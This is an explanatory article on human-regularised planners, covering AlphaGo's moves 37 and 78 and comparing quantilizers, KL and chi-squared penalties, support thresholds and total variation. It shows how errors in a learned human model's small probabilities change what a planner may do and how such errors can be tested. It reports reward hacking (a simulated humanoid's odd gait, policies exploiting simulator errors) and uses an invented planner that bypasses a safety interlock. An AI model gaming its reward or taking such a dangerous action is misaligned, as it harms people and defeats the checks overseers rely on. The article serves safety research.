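# Rare actions in learned human models: how errors in small probabilities decide what a human-regularised planner may do

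## The planner, the human model and the rare action

A human-regularised planner is an AI system that chooses actions to earn reward, a numerical score of success, while staying close to a learned model of what people would do in its place. Researchers have built such planners for board games and driving, and developers of language models use a related method when they train chatbots to earn reward. The learned model assigns a probability to every available action, and the less likely a person is to take an action, the harder it is for the planner to take it. In many situations, nearly all possible actions are ones that people hardly ever choose. The planner's freedom therefore depends largely on very small probabilities, which a model can get wrong by a factor of a hundred or a thousand even when it predicts ordinary behaviour well.

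### Two moves in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo contained a model of human play. Its move 37 in the second game surprised the commentators, and Google estimated in its account of the match that the chance of a human playing it was 1 in 10,000. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game was also a surprise, and Google gave it the same 1 in 10,000 chance. That move led to Lee's only win.

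Move 37 was a good action that people almost never take. If the designers had required AlphaGo to play as people play, the program would probably have had to reject it. A rule against any move less likely than 1 in 1,000 would also have barred move 78, which a person played in a serious game, even though such a rule is meant to permit what people do. Both moves had the same estimated probability, so nobody could have told from that figure alone which one a human would play.

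AlphaGo was under no such rule. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and the version that met Lee worked along similar lines, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network learned to predict human moves, and its predictions then steered a search through possible continuations. At each step of a simulated game the search followed the move with the highest sum of Q, the move's estimated value so far, and a bonus u:

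u = c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the human model's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant, set to 5 in the match against Fan Hui. An untried move with P = 1/10,000 has a bonus of 0.05 when N is 10,000 and 0.5 when N is a million, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. So a small human probability delays the first trial of a move but doesn't rule the move out. As the search tries the move more often, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on the move's estimated value. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

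*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a search of this kind approximately maximises value minus a penalty for departing from the human predictions. The human model therefore did shift AlphaGo's choices towards human moves. But that penalty is averaged over the moves the human model favours and hardly depends on how rare the program's own choice is, so a move that is better by a wide enough margin can be chosen however improbable it was. A human-regularised planner more often uses a penalty averaged over its own actions, which keeps growing as the human probability of the chosen action falls.

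The two moves do not show that AlphaGo's human model was wrong. The machine played move 37, and its choice is not evidence of how often people make such a move. A person did play move 78, but an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should happen about once in 10,000 tries, and tries add up quickly in Go. Silver and colleagues give about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. Suppose that 50 of the 250 each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000. A person will then play one of those 50 on one turn in 200, so somebody who makes 75 moves a game for five games should produce about two such surprises in the match, and commentators remember the one that won. To show that the model was wrong, a tester would have to collect many moves whose probabilities the model put near 1 in 10,000 and count how often people played them.

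A move's probability also depends on which people are being modelled. The published network learned from players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online Go server, and a move that they would play 1 time in 10,000 may be more likely from a world champion. However, Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, cited the 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 right after saying that no experienced human would ever have played it. If that remark is literally true, the figure was far too high.

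### Why designers keep a planner near people

Designers rarely write down everything they care about, and a planner that pursues an incomplete reward with enough skill will sacrifice whatever they left out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (MIRI, 2015) announces Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers", which are planners that sample from the better-scoring part of a human-like range of actions. It gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does so whether or not it causes a crash. Milder cases have already happened. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) lists a simulated humanoid that learned a crazed gait when researchers rewarded it for walking, and policies that scored well by exploiting errors in a simulator and would have achieved little in the real world.

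*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts a definition in which *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimises a stand-in for the true reward and ends up with less true reward than a reference policy. If the reference is human behaviour, the planner has hacked its reward when it optimises the stand-in and achieves less true reward than people would have. Staying close to the reference helps because the stand-in is most reliable there. Developers who fit a reward to samples of an initial policy's behaviour have checked it only on behaviour of that kind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a penalty on departures from the initial policy as the most common remedy, but notes that the penalty also limits how much the planner can learn.

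Cohen and colleagues ask only that designers can trust the people to avoid the bad outcomes at issue, not that the people be admirable in every way.

The other motive is that people who live or work alongside the planner need it to behave as they expect. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local human convention rather than its own solution, however efficient. Overseers need this even more, because they have to anticipate what a system will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that observation alone is not enough, because several different internal models can fit everything an AI has done in one setting and still lead to different decisions in another. The paper then defines a modest goal, *weak predictability*, which observers reach when they can guarantee that the AI will not take at least one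 particular decision. If the decisions they can rule out are the unsafe ones, they have a safety guarantee. Tying a planner to human conduct is one way to rule out decisions, because overseers have a fair idea of what people would never do, but it works only if the human model gives those actions almost no probability.

In some domains, a planner can stay close to human behaviour with little loss of performance. The driving agents in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained against copies of themselves, some with a penalty for departing from a policy copied from human drivers and some without. Both groups learned to drive about equally effectively, but the unpenalised agents moved steadily further from human driving during training, while the penalised ones stayed near it. In chess, Jacob and colleagues took a network that imitates players rated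 around 1900 and added a search that was kept close to the network's policy. The share of human moves that the system predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In chess and Go, some settings of the search beat the network alone in more than 90% of games while still predicting human moves better. Both results concern typical behaviour and don't show what happens with actions that people take once in ten thousand times or less.

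### Training a model to predict people

In a given situation, the *human policy* p gives the true probability p(a) that the people designers want to imitate would take action a. Nobody observes p directly, so the *human model* p̂ estimates it from records of what people did. The *planner* π chooses actions for reward while staying close to p̂. Because the planner has no access to p, any error in p̂ directly affects what the planner may do.

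The standard way to obtain p̂ is *behavioural cloning*, which *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) defines as learning the policy that makes the recorded human actions most likely. Developers show a neural network a recorded situation, and the network spreads a total probability of 1 over the available actions. They look up what the person did and charge the network −ln p̂(a) for that action: nothing if it had probability 1, 4.6 if it had 1 in 100, 9.2 if it had 1 in 10,000. Then they adjust the network to lower the charge and move on to the next record. AlphaGo's network went through 28.4 million training positions in this way. In the long run the average charge is

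−Σ p(a) ln p̂(a) = H(p) + KL(p‖p̂)

where H(p), the entropy, reflects how unpredictable the people themselves are, and KL(p‖p̂), the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the estimate is from the truth, in units called nats. The second term is never negative and vanishes only when p̂ = p. With unlimited records and a perfectly flexible network, cloning would recover the human policy exactly.

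Records of human behaviour are finite, so models learned from them contain errors. The Diplomacy paper observes that cloned policies in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they imitate. Cohen and colleagues give a more basic reason to expect error. A careful learner in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out much, so it has to leave some probability on actions that the people it imitates would never take.

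The *tail* is the set of actions to which p or p̂ gives a very small probability. The *tail ratio* of a rare action is p̂(a)/p(a). If the ratio is below 1, the model underestimates the action, and the planner may lose access to something that people legitimately do. The model overestimates the action when the ratio is above 1, which lets the planner do something that people do far less often than the model implies, or never do. *Tail calibration* is agreement between the model's small probabilities and the rates at which people take those actions.

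The usual scores for a human model barely reflect its tail probabilities. AlphaGo's network picked the expert's actual move in 57% of positions held back from training, the best published result at the time, but this score depends only on the top-ranked move. Multiplying or dividing every tail probability by ten would leave it almost unchanged. Tail probabilities also depend on settings that look harmless. Silver and colleagues applied a "softmax temperature" of 0.67 to the network's output before the search used it. By the usual convention, this raises each probability to a power of about 1.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1. The moves keep their ranking, but a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 drops to a few in a million. Google did not specify whether its figure for move 37 came from before or after that step.

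### The shutdown and the bypass

An invented example illustrates the two errors. A planner runs an industrial production line, and its designers keep its behaviour close to a model of human operators. Its options include two that operators rarely choose. One is to shut the line down, which is legitimate and sometimes right. The other is to bypass the safety interlock, which is dangerous because the interlock stops the machinery when somebody opens a guard.

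| Action | Human policy p | Human model p̂ | Tail ratio p̂/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the line down (legitimate) | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | 0.01 |
| Bypass the safety interlock (dangerous) | 1 in 100,000,000 (10⁻⁸) | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 1,000 |

Suppose the same kind of decision comes up once a minute. Real operators would shut the line down about once a week and bypass the interlock about once every 190 years. An operator who behaved as the model predicts would shut the line down about once every two years and bypass the interlock about once every ten weeks.

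The errors matter here mainly because they reverse which action is more likely. Operators are 10,000 times as likely to choose the shutdown as the bypass, but the model assigns the bypass ten times the probability of the shutdown. If designers knew p, they could set a cutoff anywhere between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ to permit the shutdown and block the bypass. With p̂, any cutoff low enough to permit the shutdown also permits the bypass.

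The example assumes that the true human policy ranks the two actions correctly, with the dangerous one much rarer, so the problem comes entirely from the estimate. This assumption favours the method, and it does not always hold. People take some harmful actions often, and move 37 was excellent but almost unheard of.

Errors of this kind arise easily. A week's log of the line has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no shutdown, and a network trained on it could easily underestimate how often shutdowns happen. A year's log would contain about fifty, enough to correct that mistake. It would almost certainly contain no bypass, and neither would the logs of the next several decades, so the records would provide no count for correcting the model's estimate of how often bypasses happen.

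The training loss also does little to compensate. If each error is taken alone, with the other probabilities in their correct proportions, the hundredfold underestimate of the shutdown adds about 0.00036 nats to the average loss per decision, and the thousandfold overestimate of the bypass adds about 0.00001. Correcting the bypass error, which allows the dangerous action, would therefore reduce the loss only about 1/36 as much as correcting the shutdown error, which blocks the legitimate one.

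## What each constraint lets the planner do

Designers can tie a planner to a human model in several ways, and each turns the model's probability for an action into a different limit. The production line example shows how much the choice matters. Its model estimates the probability of a shutdown at 10⁻⁶ (true rate 10⁻⁴) and of a bypass at 10⁻⁵ (true rate 10⁻⁸). Let r(a) be the reward of an action a, and c(a) ≥ 0 its hidden cost, meaning harm that the reward leaves out. All the calculations concern a single decision.

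### The quantilizer

A quantilizer ranks the available actions by reward and works down from the best one until it has collected a fraction q of the human model's probability. It then picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to p̂. Since the group holds only q of the total, each action in it ends up with probability p̂(a)/q. The last action to enter may fit only partly, in which case it gets less. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes out the proof that no action can exceed this cap:

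π(a) ≤ p̂(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives a limit on the planner's expected harm:

E_π[c] ≤ E_p̂[c]/q

Taylor's guarantee limits E_π[c], the average hidden cost when the planner chooses, to a fixed multiple of E_p̂[c], the average when the human model chooses. In MIRI's two examples, a quantilizer that draws on the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the average hidden cost of its base distribution, and one that draws on the top 1% has at most 100 times. Designers don't have to know which actions carry the hidden cost, and a reward that is wildly wrong about an action can't push that action's probability above its cap.

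No other rule gives a better guarantee than the quantilizer from the same knowledge. Suppose designers know only that the human model's hidden cost averages at most h. An adversary who can place the cost anywhere will put all of it on the action where π(a)/p̂(a) is largest. The cost there can be as high as h/p̂(a), so the planner's average cost is h times that ratio. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest ratio. Among planners whose largest ratio is 1/q, the quantilizer gets the most reward, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as that limit allows and the others none. In Carey's restatement of Taylor's theorem, a planner also has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution.

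The trouble is that the guarantee compares the planner with the human model, whereas designers trust the people. To bring the people in, write p̂(a) as p(a) times the tail ratio, and let T be the largest tail ratio among actions that do harm. Then E_p̂[c] is at most T times E_p[c], and

E_π[c] ≤ (T/q) · E_p[c]

If the bypass is the only harmful action on the production line, T is 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then do 100,000 times as much expected harm as the operators, rather than 100 times. If operators never bypass the interlock, T is infinite and the guarantee sets no limit on expected harm. However, T is the worst case. The exact factor is an average of the tail ratios, weighted by how much each action contributes to the operators' expected harm, so overestimating the probability of an action that people rarely take and that causes only slight harm has little effect.

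With q = 0.01, the caps are 10⁻⁴ for the shutdown and 10⁻³ for the bypass. If the designers had the true policy, the caps would be 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶. At one decision a minute, the planner may use the bypass about every 17 hours, rather than about every two years under the true policy's cap. The shutdown cap happens to equal the operators' own rate, so the planner could not stop the line more often than they do, however strong the reasons for stopping it.

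The planner reaches an action's cap only if the action's reward puts it in the top group. A reward based on output would probably rank the bypass near the top and the shutdown near the bottom, and then the quantilizer would never shut the line down, whatever probability the model gave to a shutdown. Caps also add up across actions. If there are a thousand ways to bypass the interlock and the model gives each a probability of 10⁻⁵, together they make up 1% of the model's probability, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a reward that ranks them highest will always bypass the interlock.

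### The KL penalty

A planner with a KL penalty pays β for every nat of divergence from the human model. It maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/p̂(a))

A small increase in π(a) changes this total at the rate r(a) − β ln(π(a)/p̂(a)) − β. At the best policy the rate is the same for every action, because otherwise the planner could gain by moving probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. Solving for π gives

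π(a) = p̂(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The planner starts from the human model and multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

Now compare a rare action with an ordinary one, to which the model gives a probability close to 1. The two become equally likely when the rare action's reward is higher by

β · ln(1/p̂(a))

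The planner's penalty for the shutdown is 13.8β, and would be 9.2β if the model had the shutdown's probability right. The penalty for the bypass is 11.5β and should be 18.4β. The bypass therefore has a smaller penalty than the shutdown under the model, although under the true policy its penalty would be twice the shutdown's.

For any given reward, a thousandfold overestimate of the bypass's probability multiplies the odds that the planner chooses it over the ordinary action by a thousand. The overestimate reduces the penalty on the bypass by only 6.9β, because the penalty is logarithmic, but the reward acts through an exponential, which undoes the logarithm. Suppose that β is 0.08, the ordinary action earns 0, and the rare action earns 1. The planner then bypasses the interlock 73% of the time, whereas it would do so 0.3% of the time if it used the true human policy instead of the learned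 model. If the reward favours the shutdown by the same margin, perhaps because the machinery is about to break, the planner shuts the line down 21% of the time, compared with 96% if it used the true policy.

The quantilizer's cap is the same for every reward function, but the KL penalty's cap depends on the range of the rewards. If rewards span a range R, the penalised planner can multiply an action's probability by up to exp(R/β), a limit that appears in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). In the example that factor is about 268,000. Doubling the range would square it, so to work out what their penalty permits, designers have to know how large the rewards can get, including mistaken ones.

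### The KL budget

Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a language model with a KL penalty. Once the agent found a strategy whose reward was high enough, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. They switched to a budget, using a network built so that its divergence from the base model could not exceed a set number of nats. For a single decision, the best policy under a budget has the same exponential form as under a penalty, but β adjusts to the rewards. If all rewards double, β doubles too and the policy does not change.

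To give a rare action a probability s while keeping the other actions in their usual proportions, the planner has to spend

s · ln(s/p̂(a)) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p̂(a)))

A 1% chance of a bypass uses about 0.06 nats under the model but would use about 0.13 under the true policy. For a 1% chance of a shutdown, the figures are about 0.08 and 0.04 nats, respectively.

A large error in a small probability has only a modest effect on what a KL budget allows. A budget of 0.06 nats allows the planner a 1% chance of bypassing the interlock. If the designers replaced the model with the true policy, the same budget would still allow a chance of about 0.5%, so a thousandfold error only doubles what the planner can do. But even the corrected figure is alarming, because operators bypass the interlock once in 100 million decisions and the planner could do so once in 200. Both results arise because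 the limit set by a KL budget depends only weakly on small probabilities.

The reason is that KL divergence averages the log ratio over the planner's own actions. An action that the planner takes 1% of the time contributes only 1% of its log ratio, however large that is. The same averaging gives an exact formula for the effect of model error:

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖p̂) + E_π[ln(p̂/p)]

The planner's distance from real people is its distance from the model plus the average log tail ratio of the actions it takes. For the 1% bypass, the added term is 0.01 × 6.9, or about 0.07 nats, which raises the distance from 0.06 nats for the model to 0.13 for real people.

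Good imitation does not guarantee that the added term is small. Training a human model reduces KL(p‖p̂), which averages over what people do, while the added term averages over what the planner does. In a two-action example from Cohen and colleagues, the trusted people never take one of the actions, while the model and the planner both take it with the same small probability. The planner's divergence from the model is then zero and the people's divergence from the model is close to zero, but the planner's divergence from the people is infinite.

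### Chi-squared divergence

Some researchers have concluded that KL divergence charges too little for rare actions, and they replace it with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖p̂) = E_π[π(a)/p̂(a) − 1]

(Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as half of this quantity.) *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the KL and chi-squared penalties in terms of the log ratio of π to the base policy. The KL penalty on an action grows linearly with that log ratio, and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

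An action a that the planner takes with probability s adds about s²/p̂(a) to the chi-squared penalty. A 1% chance of the bypass therefore adds about 10 under the model and about 10,000 under the true policy, a far wider gap than the one between 0.06 and 0.13 nats. A 1% chance of a shutdown adds about 100 under the model and about 1 under the true policy. With accurate probabilities, chi-squared regularisation would therefore penalise the bypass about 10,000 times as much as the shutdown, but with this model it penalises the shutdown about ten times as much as the bypass.

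A chi-squared penalty also caps the ratio π(a)/p̂(a) at a much lower value than a KL penalty does. If the planner maximises reward minus β times half the divergence, the same balancing argument as before shows that the ratio rises linearly with reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The ratio can then be no larger than 1 + R/β. Huang and colleagues prove a limit of this form, up to a constant factor, for a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL. In the earlier example, with β = 0.08 and rewards between 0 and 1, the pure chi-squared penalty limits the ratio to 13.5, so the bypass has a probability of at most about 1.4 in 10,000, compared with 73% under the KL penalty.

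Both papers propose the change because of errors in the reward, not in the human model. Huang and colleagues study language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. Their result relies on a coverage number, which equals 1 + χ² and describes how well the training responses represent a given policy. Their algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to this coverage number to do nearly as well as that policy. The reference policy wrote the training responses in their setting, so the coverage number is correct by construction. For a human-regularised planner, the number can be wrong if designers checked the reward against what people did but measure the planner's distance from p̂. For a policy that bypasses the interlock 1% of the time, they would compute a coverage number of about 11 when the real one is about 10,000.

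The same gap undermines the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the reward the planner sees has a correlation ρ with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. They prove that the planner's true reward will exceed the base policy's if the gain in visible reward, measured in standard deviations, is more than

√((1 − ρ²) · χ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, a gain of 1.4 standard deviations is enough when χ² = 10, but the planner needs a gain of 44 standard deviations when χ² = 10,000. No ordinary reward could produce a gain that large. If the correlation holds for real operators and the designers use the human model's χ², they will accept a planner after a gain of 1.4 standard deviations, even though that gain proves nothing.

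Experiments support chi-squared, but less broadly than the theory suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues trained planners with flawed rewards in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a small gridworld. When they applied the penalties to action probabilities, chi-squared produced a higher median true reward than KL in two environments and a slightly lower one in three, and most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Chi-squared had a clear advantage when they instead penalised differences in how often the planner reached each combination of situation and action. It did better than KL in all four environments where they tried this, scoring 9.17 against 6.86 in the gridworld. These planners stayed close to the base policy itself, so the results don't cover a base policy that is a faulty estimate of somebody else's behaviour.

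### From the KL penalty to the quantilizer

These measures all belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. For a number α greater than 1,

D_α(π‖p̂) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_π[(π(a)/p̂(a))^(α−1)]

As α falls towards 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, it becomes the maximum log ratio, ln max π(a)/p̂(a), which depends only on the action whose probability the planner has raised by the largest factor.

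Taylor proposed having the planner maximise the reward minus a multiple of D_α. When α = 1, this gives the same exponential policy as the KL penalty. As α goes to infinity, it gives a quantilizer, because the penalty then depends only on the largest ratio between the planner's probability for an action and the human model's, so the planner can raise every high-scoring action to that ratio without increasing the penalty. A designer can therefore move between the two rules by changing α.

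The 1% bypass shows how α changes the effect of tail errors. At α = 1, its charge is 0.06 under the model and 0.13 under the true policy. At α = 2 the charges are 2.4 and 9.2, and for the maximum log ratio they are 6.9 and 13.8. From α = 2 upwards, the error lowers the charge by almost ln 1,000 = 6.9, because the planner can no longer dilute a large ratio by taking the action rarely. High values of α therefore make the limits on the planner depend heavily on the model's tail probabilities, which helps if those probabilities are accurate and does harm if they are not.

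A high α also limits what the planner can achieve with methods of its own. Taylor gives the example of a Sudoku that a person and an AI can both solve, but by different methods. Suppose the AI learns to imitate how the person fills in the grid but can't reproduce the reasoning, so its human model rarely produces a correct solution. A quantilizer built on that model with a high α will rarely solve the puzzle either. With a low α it can solve the puzzle, but not necessarily as a person would.

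### Support thresholds and total variation

The simplest rule is a support threshold, which allows an action if p̂(a) is above a fixed value ε and forbids it otherwise. On the production line, any ε between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ allows the bypass and forbids the shutdown. A higher threshold forbids both, and a lower one allows both.

Once an action has passed, the rule places no further limit on it, so the planner can bypass the interlock every time. An admitted action has a true probability of at least ε divided by its tail ratio, so its hidden cost can't be more than T/ε times the operators' average. This is the quantilizer's bound with ε in place of q, and it is much weaker because ε is normally far smaller than q. A tail error matters only if it puts p̂ and p on opposite sides of ε, which most don't. With ε = 10⁻³, for instance, neither of the two errors on the production line changes what the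 planner may do, although it can then never shut the line down.

Total variation distance measures how much probability the planner has moved from some actions to others:

½ Σ |π(a) − p̂(a)|

Moving 1% of the probability onto the bypass gives a total variation distance of almost exactly 0.01 from the human model, whether the model gives the bypass 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁸ or zero. Errors in these small probabilities therefore have almost no effect on the constraint. A planner with a limit on total variation can put all the probability it is allowed to move onto an action that no person has ever taken.

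Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, the only actions the planner takes more often than the base policy are those with the highest possible expected reward. To see why in a single decision, suppose the planner had raised the probability of a second-best action. It could shift the extra probability to the best action, which would increase its reward without increasing its distance from the base policy. All the probability it moves therefore goes to the action with the highest expected reward. Designers use a constraint because they fear that this action is a bad one. The theorem holds even when the base policy is a perfect copy of trustworthy people.

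KL divergence behaves better in this respect, as noted in the same paper, because a planner with a finite divergence from the base policy cannot take an action that is impossible under that policy. In practice, this rules out hardly any actions when the base policy is a learned human model, because the usual output layer of a neural network gives every action a nonzero probability.

### The effect of a k-fold error

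The table shows how a tail ratio k affects each rule, where k below 1 means an underestimate. The last two columns give the highest probability the planner can assign to each action, first with the human model and then with the true policy. The settings are illustrative, so the rows don't show which rule is strictest.

| Rule and setting | Effect of a tail ratio k | Shutdown: model / truth | Bypass: model / truth |
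|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Multiplies the cap by k | 0.01% / 1% | 0.1% / 0.0001% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.08, reward advantage 1 | Multiplies the odds by k; lowers the price by β ln k | 21% / 96% | 73% / 0.3% |
| KL budget, 0.06 nats | Lowers the charge for probability s by s ln k | 0.8% / 1.5% | 1% / 0.5% |
| Chi-squared budget, 10 | Multiplies the highest probability by about √k | 0.3% / 3% | 1% / 0.03% |
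| Support threshold, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁶ | None, unless p and p̂ lie on opposite sides of ε | 0 / 100% | 100% / 0 |
| Total variation budget, 0.01 | Almost none | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% |

The quantilizer's advantage is that its guarantee holds despite any error in the reward and requires only a ranking of the actions. But the constraint also makes the planner less capable. Even with a perfect human model, the quantilizer in the table can shut the line down in at most 1% of the decisions where shutting down is the best choice. Under the same rule, AlphaGo could have played move 37 at most once in a hundred tries, if Google's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it was correct.

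A KL penalty suits designers who want the planner to take rare actions when the reward clearly favours them, and who trust the reward enough to allow this. It is easy to compute because the planner only has to sample its own actions and average their log ratios. A budget is better when nobody knows in advance how large the rewards will be, though how it behaves over a long series of decisions is a separate problem. Chi-squared is better if the small probabilities are accurate and the main worry is that people have checked the reward only on familiar behaviour.

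A threshold is practical because overseers can print and read the list of permitted actions, and can build in a safety margin. If they believe that no dangerous action has a true probability above 10⁻⁸ or a tail ratio above 1,000, a threshold of 10⁻⁵ excludes all dangerous actions. It also excludes the shutdown and every other legitimate action to which the model assigns a probability of 10⁻⁵ or less. Total variation is hard to justify as a safety constraint, because the same property that makes it insensitive to errors in the tail also makes it insensitive to whether people would ever take an action.

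## Testing the small probabilities of a human model

Developers usually test a human model on held-out records, which are human decisions that they kept out of training. They score it by the same average charge as in training, which errors in the tail hardly affect. Take an action that people choose with a small probability p, and let the model's estimate be k times as large, with its other probabilities in the right proportions. The error then adds about

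p · (k − 1 − ln k)

to the average loss per decision. This formula gives the figures quoted earlier for the production line: 10⁻⁴ × 3.6, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ nats, for the shutdown (k = 0.01), and 10⁻⁸ × 992, or about 10⁻⁵ nats, for the bypass (k = 1,000). When k is large, the formula comes to roughly p̂(a) itself, because the only cost of overestimating an action is that slightly less probability remains for the actions people do take.

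Neither error would be visible in the average loss. If the loss varies by about 1 nat from one decision to the next, the average over a million held-out decisions has a standard error of 0.001 nats, about three times the shutdown error's contribution and a hundred times the bypass error's. A larger test set would reduce the noise, but the average loss also includes H(p), the people's own unpredictability, which nobody knows. A tester who measures 1.2000 nats can't tell whether a perfect model would have scored 1.2000 or 1.1996. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, make the same criticism of perplexity, the usual score for language models, which is the exponential of the average loss. A good perplexity shows that the model gives unseen text a high probability on average, but it doesn't show whether any individual probability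 is right.

### A good score with a bad tail

A model could copy the human policy exactly 99.9% of the time and otherwise pick from a list of actions that people never take. Every human action would keep 99.9% of its true probability, so the log loss would rise by −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, per decision, whatever the list contains. But a quantilizer built on this model, with q = 0.001 and a reward that ranks the listed actions highest, would choose from the list every time.

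Cohen and colleagues state the general point as their Proposition 1. For any ε > 0, however small, it is possible that

KL(p‖p̂) ≤ ε and KL(π‖p̂) ≤ ε, while KL(π‖p) = ∞

The proof is the two-action example described earlier. The model and the planner both give probability ε/2 (for ε up to 1) to the action that people never take. With ε = 0.002, the model's loss is only 0.001 nats above the minimum. Cohen and colleagues add that a small KL(p‖p̂) is typically all that imitation can achieve, so even an excellent result on the usual test doesn't limit how far the planner can diverge from people.

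In the proposition, KL(π‖p) is infinite only because people never take the action. If they took it once in 100 million decisions, KL(π‖p) would be only about 0.01 nats, although the planner would still take the action 100,000 times as often as they do. The tail ratio is therefore a better guide for testers than any of the three divergences.

Changing the scoring method does not remove the problem. A *proper scoring rule*, such as the logarithmic loss, gives the best average score when the forecast equals the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under every such rule, a forecast with a badly wrong tail can score almost perfectly on average. They mix the true distribution with a small share λ of a heavier-tailed one. The expected score worsens by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed amount, so a small enough λ brings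 it arbitrarily close to the best possible score. Far enough into the tail, however, the mixture overestimates the probability of extreme outcomes by an arbitrarily large factor. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that combining several scoring rules does not help either.

These theorems concern numerical outcomes, such as rainfall, as they become arbitrarily extreme. A planner, however, often chooses from a finite list of actions, and its designers care about particular probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵. Brehmer and Strokorb note that less extreme features, such as a high quantile, are easier to score. The obstacle is then the amount of data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that judging forecasts of rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

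### What counting can settle

Testers can count how often people took an action instead of relying on the average loss. If the action's probability is p, the chance that it never appears in N comparable decisions is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np), which falls to 5% when Np is about 3. So if the action never appears in N decisions, a tester can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

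A year on the production line contains about 526,000 decisions. If none of them was a bypass, the upper limit on the probability of a bypass is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is low enough to reject the model's estimate of 10⁻⁵. The absence of bypasses from the logs is therefore evidence, provided that the tester thought to look for them. But lowering the limit to the true value of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million decisions, or about 570 years.

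Measuring a rate takes more data than setting an upper limit on it. With n occurrences, the 95% margin of error is about 2/√n of the estimate, so a tester needs 16 occurrences to estimate a rate to within 50%. That means 160,000 decisions, or about 16 weeks, for the shutdown and about 3,000 years for the bypass. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of about a million language model samples for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵, enough to produce it about ten times.

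All these figures hold only if the decisions are comparable. A human model gives a separate probability for each situation, and few situations recur exactly, so testers have to pool different ones. The count then limits only the average probability over the pool. Suppose a jam threatens an urgent delivery in one of every million decisions, and operators bypass the interlock in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Their average rate is 10⁻⁸, as in the example, but the true probability during such a jam is a million times higher.

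The *Good–Turing estimate* of the total probability of actions that nobody has taken yet is the number of actions that appear exactly once in the log, divided by N. An action with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^(N−1) to this estimate on average, which is also the chance that the action is missing from N − 1 decisions and then turns up in the next one. Adding up over all actions gives the chance that the next decision is something new. If 53 kinds of action appear exactly once in the year's log, people should do something new about once in 10,000 decisions. A model that gives 1% of its probability to actions absent from the log therefore overestimates them, as a group, by a factor of about 100.

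This is one of the few checks that can reveal overestimates without a list of suspect actions. But it doesn't show how the unseen probability divides between a legitimate emergency procedure and a bypass. It also needs actions that repeat. LeBrun and colleagues expect speakers to keep producing new sentences even in samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text now available for training. If nearly every sentence is new, the Good–Turing estimate is close to 1 and the tester learns little.

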